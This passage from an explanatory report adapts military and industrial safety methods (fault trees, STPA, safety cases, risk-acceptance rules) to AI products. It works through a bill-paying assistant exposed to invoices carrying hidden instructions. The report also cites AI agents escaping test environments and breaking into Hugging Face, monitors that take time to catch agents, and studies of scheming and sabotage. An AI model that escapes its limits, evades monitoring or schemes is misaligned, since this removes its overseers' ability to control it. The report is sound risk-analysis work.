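Once the safeguards are in place, an official has to accept the residual risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, the executive officer above the manager accepts serious risks, and the service's head of acquisition or that person's superior accepts high risks. A representative of the users must also formally agree to serious and high risks. MIL-STD-882E requires this representative to be equal in rank to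 the official who accepts the risk, which makes it easier for the representative to refuse.

The bill-paying firm could quickly copy the hierarchy of managers, but it has nobody of equal rank to represent its customers. Deciding who could accept a risk on the public's behalf is harder.

### Rating software by what it controls

According to MIL-STD-882E, engineers cannot base the failure probability of a software function on historical data. They can estimate how often a valve sticks by observing thousands of similar valves, but most programs are one of a kind. The standard therefore rates software by how much it controls and how severe the harm could be. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) calls this use of control categories unique to the standard. The categories refer to software that controls hardware, but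 they apply fairly well to software that controls money.

| Control category | What the software can do | Example from the bill-paying assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Act without anyone being able to detect an error and step in | Pay an approved payee up to $200 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Act, but leave time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Pay a new payee after the user confirms |
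| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issue a command that someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Pay a new payee after the user confirms, the bank checks the name and a day passes |
| 4, influential | Inform a decision, with no action needed to avoid an accident | Send a monthly summary of spending |
| 5, no safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | Change the colour of the screen |

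Payments to approved payees belong in the first category because the money arrives within minutes and the firm can't recall it. The stop button doesn't change this, since nobody would press it in time to catch a single wrong payment. Payments to new payees don't qualify for the third category. The user completes the command, as that category requires, but it also requires several independent safeguards, and the app has only a user who may not be reading and a filter that may run on the same model as the bill reader. Even the second category is lenient if the user rarely reads the screen.

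The control category and the severity determine how much work the engineers must do. For autonomous software that could cause critical harm, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. If the harm would be negligible, safety testing is enough. A programme that skips the required work must record the software's contribution to risk at a set level, up to "high". A manager must then either pay for the work or ask someone to accept the risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, a rule AI developers could borrow.

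The bill-paying firm can read its own program's code, but it can't see inside the rented model. Even the developer could not analyse the model line by line, because training produced its internal structure. If the firm rates the harm as critical, it can't finish the analysis the standard requires for an autonomous function. It could instead add enough independent safeguards to move the function into the third category, for which the standard requires an analysis of requirements and architecture and in-depth testing. A small firm could do that. The scheme therefore gives the firm a reason to take control away from a model it can't inspect.

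Civilian regulators have also borrowed the categories. A circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 450.141-1* (2020), lists them alongside severity levels for public safety. The Department of Defense (2025) warns testers that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test it. Responsibility shifts in the same way for an app that pays bills while its user is asleep.

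### Working up from the parts and down from the accident

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a system's parts. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, as MIL-P-1629. An engineer lists each part, the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, and how someone would notice the failure. Here is the start of such a list for the bill-paying assistant.

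| Part | Way it can fail | Effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill reader | Reads $120 instead of $1,200 | The supplier charges a late fee | The customer, when a reminder comes |
| Mail filter | Misses a hidden instruction | The app may propose a fraudulent payment | The user, at the confirmation screen |
| Link to the bank | Times out after the bank has accepted a payment | The app tries again and pays twice | The customer, on the bank statement |
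| Payment log | Stops recording | None at first, but staff can't trace payments later | Nobody, until staff need the log |

The method is valuable partly because it is thorough and rather dull. It leads analysts to consider the log, which few people would think of in a brainstorm about fraud. Department of Defense policy still requires the analysis but lists it under reliability, not safety.

A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes, as in the DHS example of damage to a facility. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the technique in 1962 while studying how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by mistake. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, shows how the missile's builders used it. The Air Force contract required them to calculate the probability of an inadvertent launch, identify the failures that contributed too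 much to it, and recommend changes. Seven contractors, including Boeing, drew trees for their own equipment, and one contractor combined the results.

Engineers join the events in a tree with logic gates. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later Boeing booklet for aircraft designers, explains which gate to use. Engineers use an OR gate if any one event would cause the next by itself, and an AND gate if several events have to coincide. For the bill-paying assistant, the top event might be "a fraudster receives a customer's money". An AND gate below it would join a forged invoice, a filter that misses it and a user who confirms the payment.

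How long a failure lasts matters in an AND gate, because a safeguard may fail long before anyone needs it. The Minuteman plan counted a failure that routine maintenance would find and repair as lasting 48 hours, and one that no monitor could detect as lasting the whole maintenance period. The same rule is helpful for the mail filter. If the filter breaks once a year, customers are unprotected for about two days when an alarm alerts staff, but could be unprotected for three months when staff discover the failure only in a quarterly test.

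Boeing reports that the Air Force rated Minuteman its safest long-range missile, but the company was promoting its own method, and Minuteman's solid fuel also avoided many of the dangers of the liquid-fuelled Atlas. The method also had gaps. Under the plan's ground rules, engineers assumed that failures occurred at random and started from a missile system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", so a mistake in the design itself, like the Atlas elevator's counterweights, had no obvious place in the tree.

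### Two safeguards with a common weakness

Suppose the firm screens forged invoices in two ways. The mail filter looks for suspicious messages, and a second check compares each invoice with earlier ones from the same supplier. Each misses 1 forgery in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same forgery is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose both checks run on the same rented model, and a tenth of each check's misses come from a weakness in that model which defeats both at once. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each check misses a further 0.009 for reasons of its own. The chance that both miss is about

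$$0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.00108$$

or roughly 1 in 900. About eleven times as many forgeries get past both checks, although each check is exactly as good as before.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third check on the same model, with the same weakness, would reduce the chance only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared misses, to a twentieth of the total, would reduce it to about 1 in 1,700 with only two checks. The firm could probably do this most cheaply by running one of the checks on ordinary software or on another developer's model.

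The firm could easily overlook the problem in testing. If it tested 400 forgeries like the one described earlier, there is a 65 percent chance that none would get past both checks, even with the shared weakness. The firm would have to test about 10,000 forgeries to see roughly eleven get past both checks where it expected one. It can learn more, and sooner, by asking what the two checks have in common.

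Some guidance in MIL-STD-882E also depends on whether safeguards are independent. It suggests a risk level of serious if a software defect leaves only one independent safeguard against a critical accident, and medium if it leaves two. Two checks that share a model should count as one for this purpose, or at most as slightly more than one.

### Accidents in which every part works

The duplicate payment to the plumber would not appear in the list of failing parts, because every part worked correctly and the accident came from how the parts interacted.

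In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set aside fault trees and failure modes analysis. In their view, fault trees trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Failure modes analysis lists how individual parts fail, so it is less suited to harm that arises from interactions between parts.

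An engineer who thinks of the plumber's reminder can draw a fault tree for it, and Boeing told its safety engineers to consider interactions and human error as well as broken parts. But nothing in the fault-tree method prompts the engineer to think of the reminder. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to provide that prompt.

### STPA in four steps

Leveson developed STPA from the idea that accidents happen when a system fails to keep itself within safe limits. STPA is therefore a four-step analysis of who or what controls each part of a system, what commands they give, and what information they receive in return.

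Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the bill-paying assistant, the losses include a customer losing money or a service and a third party going unpaid. One hazard is that the assistant can pay a bill without knowing whether the debt is still open. The analysts then turn the hazard into a rule that the assistant must not pay unless it has good evidence that the money is owed. They add a fallback for when the rule fails, such as checking with the user when the evidence is unclear.

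The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows the commands going down and the information coming back.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The rented model | Update, withdraw | Usage data and the firm's complaints |
| Firm | The app | Set limits, change the model, stop all payments | The payment log and customers' complaints |
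| User | The app | Approve, pause, edit the payee list | Confirmation requests and bank statements |
| App | The bank account | Pay | E-mail, and notice that the money has left |

The last row shows a gap. The bank notifies the app that the money has left, but the app has to infer from e-mail whether the plumber considers the bill paid.

In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. It can be missing when the system needs it, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The four possibilities for a command to pay a bill might look like this.

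| Problem with the command | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The filter blocks a genuine insurance bill | The policy lapses |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The app pays a reminder for a bill it has already paid | The rent bounces |
| Badly timed | The app pays the plumber the day before the rent is due | The rent bounces, although both bills were genuine |
| Continued too long | The app keeps paying a gym that still sends invoices after the user has cancelled | The user pays for nothing |

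The third row describes an accident that none of the firm's safeguards address. Both payments are correct, and only their order does harm.

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why a controller would give an unsafe command. Every controller acts on a picture of the system, and that picture can be wrong. The app might pay the reminder because it identifies bills by reference number, and the plumber's software gives each reminder a new one. Matching payments by payee and amount would prevent that. But if the customer had paid the plumber in cash, the app would still pay the reminder, even with a complete and correct record of its own payments. The app would have to ask the user whether they had already paid, at least for one-off bills from tradespeople.

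Every extra question makes users more likely to tap "yes" without reading. This is a risk because the user's approval is also the defence against forged invoices, as the same diagram shows. The firm might make up for the new question by dropping a less useful one, such as the request to confirm a large but regular electricity bill.

STPA gives no probabilities, and different analysts can draw different diagrams of the same system. It also takes longer than a pre-mortem, which found the duplicate payment too. The pre-mortem found it because a participant thought of it, whereas analysts using STPA would find it anyway by asking the four questions about each command.

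### Three system methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues tried STPA and two related methods on a much larger system, an AI company that uses its own models to write code. They studied loss of control over the changes that AI makes to the company's code and other internal systems. They based their generic company on published safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and research, and assumed that it already had substantial safeguards, including monitoring, restricted environments and human review of code.

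One of the related methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in an early design. It produced about 50 points at which the published plans were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents gave plenty of detail about monitoring and access controls but much less about who was responsible for them. Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on who may have access to what
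- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries of them
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system's work
- reporting incidents

California law requires the assessments and the summaries, so outsiders might expect to see who is responsible for them. The documents also name an executive who can expand a model's use by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but they name nobody with matching authority to reduce its use.

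Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in what companies publish. A company may well have an owner for each duty and not say so. Still, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to define who may stop a test and who may approve its restart, which suggests it had not clearly assigned those duties before. Naming an owner doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it avoids an argument over who decides during an incident.

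The controllers in the STPA part of the study were the safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI coding agent. One of the unsafe commands is a shutdown order that comes after the agent has done the harm. The order can be late even when the shutdown mechanism works, because an alert waits in a queue or staff have to follow a slow procedure. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring of coding agents took about 30 minutes to review their activity, which is enough time for an agent to do a great deal.

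The remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up through ordinary work without any failure. One pattern it revealed is a shared cause that grows over time. A company's safety policies shape its developers, AI agents, code review and monitoring. As staff grant exceptions and remove noisy alarms, each time for a sensible reason, all the safeguards weaken together.

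This could be dangerous. In the earlier calculation, if the shared portion of each check's misses grows from a tenth to a half, the chance that both checks miss the same case rises from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 200. Testing each check separately would not reveal the change, because each would still miss 1 case in 100.

Another pattern can arise in code review, when an AI agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check that the code matches it, instead of judging the code on its own. A company could test this cheaply by giving some reviewers only the code and comparing the errors they find with those found by reviewers who read the explanation first.

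Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They had no access to a real company's operations and have not confirmed that any of the patterns occur. FRAM in particular is meant for observing how people really work, but they had only descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They used language models to suggest and sort some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. Other analysts could reasonably have drawn the system differently.

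They also argue that tests of a model alone would not have revealed these problems. That is almost certainly true of the missing owners, since benchmarks don't measure how an organisation assigns responsibility. The study provides no evidence on whether fixing the problems would prevent accidents. A company could find out more by running the same analysis with its own incident records.

### Estimating risks that have no record

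Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found, because they had no data on how often anything went wrong and didn't want to give a false impression of precision. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, think AI risk management needs numerical estimates. They want developers to set out each path from a hazard to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. They argue that estimates made without scenarios miss important paths, and that developers need estimates to decide which safeguards are worth their cost. Where data are scarce, they would use structured expert judgement, state the uncertainty and update the estimates after tests and incidents.

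Part of their case comes from other industries. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against particular disasters. They accept that current AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees of that kind, and recommend research on systems that developers can prove are safe.

The comparison is less encouraging than it seems. Aviation and nuclear power have long records of how their parts fail, and their designs change slowly. Finance also has plenty of data, but before the 2008 crisis many banks relied on models that underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. These models multiplied the probabilities of individual defaults as if they were independent, even though the defaults shared a cause.

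Carlucci and colleagues argue that quantified modelling fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of whether models tend to behave badly are still immature. The researchers consider the method more suitable for cyberattacks, which have a standard list of attackers' methods and decades of evidence. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

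A clean record says very little when it is short. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without a catastrophic loss of control. If every year carried the same independent risk, the 95 percent upper bound on that yearly risk would be

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

The record therefore rules out only a yearly risk above 53 percent. Even that conclusion is too strong, because 2026 models are far more capable than 2022 models.

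However, past incidents may provide evidence for some steps in a scenario. The incidents of July 2026 showed that agents can get out of a test environment and that staff can take days to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of an agent somewhere escaping its limits is 0.5 a year, and that staff fail to stop 1 in 10 such agents within a week. Nobody knows how often an agent would then become impossible to stop. If experts' guesses range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk of the whole sequence is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million.

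That range is useless as a forecast, and a developer that published only its midpoint would mislead people. The model can still help compare safeguards. If better monitoring halves the share of escapes that staff fail to stop, it halves the total risk, whatever the unknown figure is. This holds only if that step is independent of the others. An agent clever enough to hide from the new monitor might also be harder to stop later, so the developer would have to examine that link before relying on the result.

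The bill-paying firm is in a far better position because, with a million bills a month, it could measure its rate of duplicate payments within weeks and use that rate to decide whether an extra question is worth the annoyance. It would still need STPA to find the case of the customer who paid in cash, because the log would record that payment as a success.

For steps whose probability nobody can estimate, a developer could adapt MIL-STD-882E's approach to software, which doesn't require a probability. The more an AI system controls and the worse the harm it could cause, the more analysis and independent safeguards it would need. Engineers would still have to judge how bad the harm could be and whether the safeguards are independent. Those judgements are difficult, but a developer can start on them before anything has gone wrong.

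## Safety cases and the level of acceptable risk

A hazard analysis gives a company a list of dangers and safeguards, but someone still has to decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. In dangerous industries, engineers set out the reasons for that decision in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a standard graphical notation.

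### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly for a particular kind of mission. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one. The safety case also includes an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the main claim, which the evidence alone does not show.

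In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want safety-case authors to attack their own case as they write it. Each doubt they record is called a "defeater", which they must either refute or openly accept as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a test's measurements from the conclusions drawn from them. If a filter missed 17 of 400 forgeries in a test, the conclusion that it will miss about 4 percent of what fraudsters send still needs its own argument.

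In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

Airliners have a much better record, but their accidents also show the need to check safety requirements for mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to build what the requirements called for. The problem has been requirements that missed a hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

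### A safety case for the bill-paying assistant

Suppose the firm that sells the bill-paying assistant wants to support the claim that, for household customers on the default settings, no more than 1 in 100 forged invoices leads to a payment to the fraudster. The claim doesn't cover duplicate payments, stolen phones or small businesses. The trial with volunteers is invented, like the filter test.

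| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt the firm must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment to a new account waits for the user's approval | A code review and 10,000 test payments | Could the rented model misread a new account number as an old one? |
| The repaired mail filter misses about 4 percent of forgeries | 17 misses among 400 new forgeries | Will real fraudsters write invoices like the testers'? |
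| Users approve about 8 percent of bills with a changed account number | 16 approvals among 200 volunteers | Are customers at home as careful as volunteers? |
| The firm will notice if these rates change | A monthly volunteer test and a count of complaints | How many customers would lose money first? |

The argument is that a forgery succeeds only if the filter misses it and the user then approves it. The chance of both is

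$$0.0425 \times 0.08 = 0.0034$$

or about 1 in 300. Even if both rates are at the top of the range that the tests allow, roughly 6 and 12 percent, the result stays below 1 in 100.

The case is weakest at the multiplication sign. The volunteers saw ordinary bills with altered numbers, whereas customers will see the forgeries that got past the filter, which are probably the most convincing ones. If customers approve half of those, the chance becomes

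$$0.0425 \times 0.5 \approx 0.021$$

or about 1 in 47, and the claim is false although every piece of evidence for it is true. The firm could start to find out in an afternoon by showing the 17 missed forgeries to new volunteers.

The doubt in the first row is serious too, because an update to the rented model could cause that mistake, as it did in the Friday exercise. The firm can't inspect the model, and the developer is unlikely to supply a safety case for it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that customers would benefit from a "component" safety case for the model they buy, but that developers of the most advanced models don't provide one. The firm could avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the account numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this sort of independent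 check, called a guard, for any component that engineers can't vouch for.

### How safe is safe enough

The sketch does not explain why 1 in 100 should be acceptable. If customers receive 1,200 forged invoices a year and somebody decides that 12 successful frauds a year are tolerable, the safeguards have to cut the number of successful frauds by a factor of 100. Engineers call this the risk reduction factor and use it to group protective functions into safety integrity levels (SILs).

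| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

By the firm's own calculations, its safeguards fall in the SIL 2 range, or in the SIL 1 range if customers approve half of the forgeries that pass the filter. A low failure rate alone wouldn't qualify the app for either level, because SIL standards also govern how engineers build and check a system.

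In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer a tolerable level of risk from the risks people already accept. Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the ordinary risks of life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. The design target was far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

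People may live with a risk only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In a 1978 survey by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people judged many everyday risks to be too high. Still, Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is useful for the bill-paying assistant. The customer chose the app, but the landlord who goes unpaid did not, and could reasonably expect a stricter limit on the risk.

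Aviation regulators reached their best-known limit by arithmetic. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, which leaves each of them with a limit of

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

per flight hour. One aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 114,000 years to use up a billion hours.

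British regulators often set two limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The idea goes back to a 1949 English court case about the death of a coal miner. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

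Suppose the bank's payee-name check would cost the firm $12,000 a year and stop three-quarters of the remaining frauds, which average $600. If 1 forgery in 300 succeeds, the check prevents about three frauds a year and saves customers $1,800, so the firm could argue that the cost is out of proportion. If 1 in 47 succeeds, the check prevents about 19 frauds and saves more than $11,000, nearly as much as it costs, so the firm ought to buy it. The uncertainty about forgeries that pass the filter therefore affects what the firm must do as well as what it may claim. The calculation also omits customers' distress and unpaid landlords, and a firm that does its own calculation will be tempted to omit them.

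Setting a limit and showing that a product meets it are separate jobs. A public body could limit the firm to 12 frauds a year without knowing how the filter works, and an engineer could show that the true number is four without the authority to decide that four is acceptable. If the firm does both jobs, it can measure its frauds first and then choose a limit it already meets.

### Old words with new meanings

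Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have conflated setting the limit on acceptable risk with showing that a system meets it, and have taken on both jobs themselves. They object partly to the terminology. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit somebody else has set, but Google DeepMind's framework described a "robustness target set based on a safety case", which means the case was used to set the limit it was supposed to meet. The framework also listed safety cases among its safeguards, although a safety case is an argument and does not itself reduce risk.

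Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red teaming, a term that AI companies took from computer security and narrowed to probing with prompts. They object that these tests have no defined setting and so can't show that a system meets any safety requirement. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular design for a particular use rather than testing vehicles in general.

The terms still carry the authority of their old meanings, so an official who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets the standards for missiles and reactors, and approve it for a use that nobody has analysed. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the companies' claims are too vague to check. For example, a promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" doesn't define a catastrophe or include a number.

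The political part of the argument applies Starr's rule that society's representatives should set the limits on risk. Legislators, regulators and the public debated those limits for nuclear power even during an arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use talk of a race with China to avoid that debate and accept risks on everyone's behalf. They want governments to convene bodies drawn from civil society, legislatures and the courts to decide how much harm is tolerable, and for whom.

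The strongest part of the argument concerns who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The company didn't have to publish its reasons, but the public neither set the test nor judged the result. The argument somewhat simplifies the history, since specialists worked out aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold and no legislature voted on it. Those specialists did work for public regulators, though, which answer to governments in a way that companies don't.

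### Models with no single use

The best reply to the critique is that a developer can't analyse the hazards of products that other firms have yet to build on its model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty, and point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. They propose that the firms building products do most of the hazard analysis, while developers study representative uses and work out which general claims about a model would help those firms most.

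These views are closer than they look. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that nobody can assess safety in the abstract, and conclude that developers shouldn't call what they write a safety case. But a developer could still support a modest claim, such as one about how often a model follows instructions hidden in an invoice, and the firm using the model to pay bills could cite that claim in its own safety case.

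Another reply is that capability thresholds can serve as a stopgap. Nobody can measure how often a model will help cause a catastrophe that has never happened. But a model that can't give useful help with a biological weapon adds little to the risk of a biological attack, however often its filters fail. Developers can test whether a model can give such help before any harm occurs.

This approach works only while models remain incapable. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research, and nine months later it declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. Ziosi and colleagues add that the risk depends on who wants to do harm and what stands in their way. They find that companies often leave out the safety margin for testing errors that the EU's code of practice calls for. The approach is a reasonable stopgap if the developer is preparing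 the argument that will replace it.

### AI safety cases beside established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, compared the AI field's safety cases with those of older industries. They presented the results at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Advocates of AI safety cases usually cite the success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this success justifies using them in AI only if developers also adopt the practices behind it.

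AI safety cases most lack continuity. Engineers in older industries begin a safety case when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired, while AI researchers have mostly written theirs for a model's release, based on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An equivalent case for a model would cover the choice of training data, the training methods and the monitoring after release.

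They also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. One template uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without arguing that those results are enough. Under another proposal, reviewers would read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases.

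Feakins and colleagues sketch the kind of safety case they want instead. It covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. For each danger, they list safeguards during development, at release and afterwards. Many of the results are given as the placeholder "X%" because nobody has supplied the numbers. The sketch shows how to organise a case, but it leaves open whether anyone could complete a convincing one. Feakins and colleagues think industry standards similar to SILs would help, but they acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

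### Company frameworks beside risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), written for a research group at Oxford, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management.

| Question | International standards | The five company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What is a risk? | A stated definition, often likelihood combined with severity | Usually left implicit |
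| Which risks count? | Those that a systematic search finds | Mostly a list chosen in advance |
| How much is acceptable? | Criteria with reasons, often numerical in high-risk industries | Levels of ability, mostly in words and seldom with reasons |
| What do test results mean? | An estimate of likelihood and severity | Often unclear |

The standards have gaps too. They predate general-purpose AI and are reviewed only every few years. The general standards also mostly lack some useful ideas from the companies' frameworks, such as a quick test that triggers a deeper one, and testing by outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues judged only what the companies had published, so a company may have better reasons for its thresholds than the ones it gives. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found that updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority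 to decide.

The group's 2026 study also identifies a problem with baselines. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what already exists. If each company compares its new model with its competitors' latest, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising. French and other European transport authorities also compare new systems with existing ones, but the state of the art they use as a baseline changes slowly. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by also estimating the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

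Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit AI, because engineers designed them for mature technology and a case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. The objection about unforeseen dangers applies to any method of deciding on a release, including an informal one, but a written case at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge.

### What developers had published by late 2026

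Google DeepMind has published an explicit safety case for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The case rests on 16 tests of abilities a model would need to scheme, five for evading oversight and 11 for understanding its own situation. DeepMind argues that a model without these abilities can't do serious harm by scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and colleagues describe checking the logic, weighing the evidence and building three counter-arguments. They found new problems that affect the scope of the case and its use in decisions, and they warn that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias.

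Anthropic has published several similar arguments without calling them safety cases. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". The February 2026 report covered four kinds of catastrophe. Its section on sabotage relies on four claims, among them that the model has no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't have hidden such goals from the tests, and then examines eight ways sabotage could happen. This is close to a safety case in form, but "very low" is not a number and so can't be compared with a regulator's limit.

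Outside review has made these reports more useful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Opus 4.6 mostly clear but identified places where more analysis would help. METR's May review of the section on automated research was more critical. METR also published its own assessment of AI agents inside companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

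In its second company-wide report, in August, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one rating rose because the company had found an eleven-month gap in a filter that screens for dangerous requests. In its February argument, the company had counted such filters among its safeguards. A safety case should explain how the company would know if a filter were off. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected little from these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself.

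OpenAI, Google and Meta publish system cards or safety reports with their models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* sensibly proposes judging these documents by whether an outsider can trace a path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A long list of benchmark scores fails that test if nobody explains what the scores imply.

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and AI can now write such documents faster than executives can read them. Barrett and colleagues worry that a company could have an impressive safety case that the person approving a release doesn't understand. They propose that this person have to explain the case, use it to make predictions, challenge it and say what would change their mind. They haven't yet tested whether such an examination works. The bill-paying firm could try it by asking its chief executive,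 without the document in front of them, which result would overturn the claim about forged invoices. A chief executive who understood the case would mention the 17 forgeries that the filter missed.

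## Which military assumptions hold for civilian AI products

The bill-paying firm's chief executive could explain the safety case perfectly and still approve an unsafe product if the method behind it assumes something true of a missile crew but not of a household. Six assumptions recur in the borrowed methods, and each is at least partly false for a consumer AI product.

| Military practice assumes | For a consumer AI product | Methods most affected | Possible repair |
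|---|---|---|---|
| There is an opponent | Fraudsters attack some products, but a product can also harm people who use it as intended | Red cells, wargames, hostile prompts | Ask whom the product could hurt when nobody attacks it |
| One authority can give orders, stop the system and accept risk | The developer, the host, the firm and the user each control a part, and nobody controls downloaded copies | Decision points, emergency plans, risk acceptance | Agree beforehand who may stop what, and release models in stages |
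| Users have training and obey orders | Anybody can sign up, including children | Warnings, procedures, confirmation screens | Remove the hazard, or find out who the user is |
| A mission can justify losses | The company gains while other people may bear the loss | Risk matrices, decisions on residual risk | Public limits, with stricter ones for people who had no real choice |
| Findings can stay secret | Other companies may have the same fault | Red-team reports, after-action reviews | Shared reports and legal protection for outside testers |
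| The system changes slowly, and operations end | Models change every few months, and a product may outlast its maker | Product tests, safety cases | Retest after specified changes |

### Harm without an opponent

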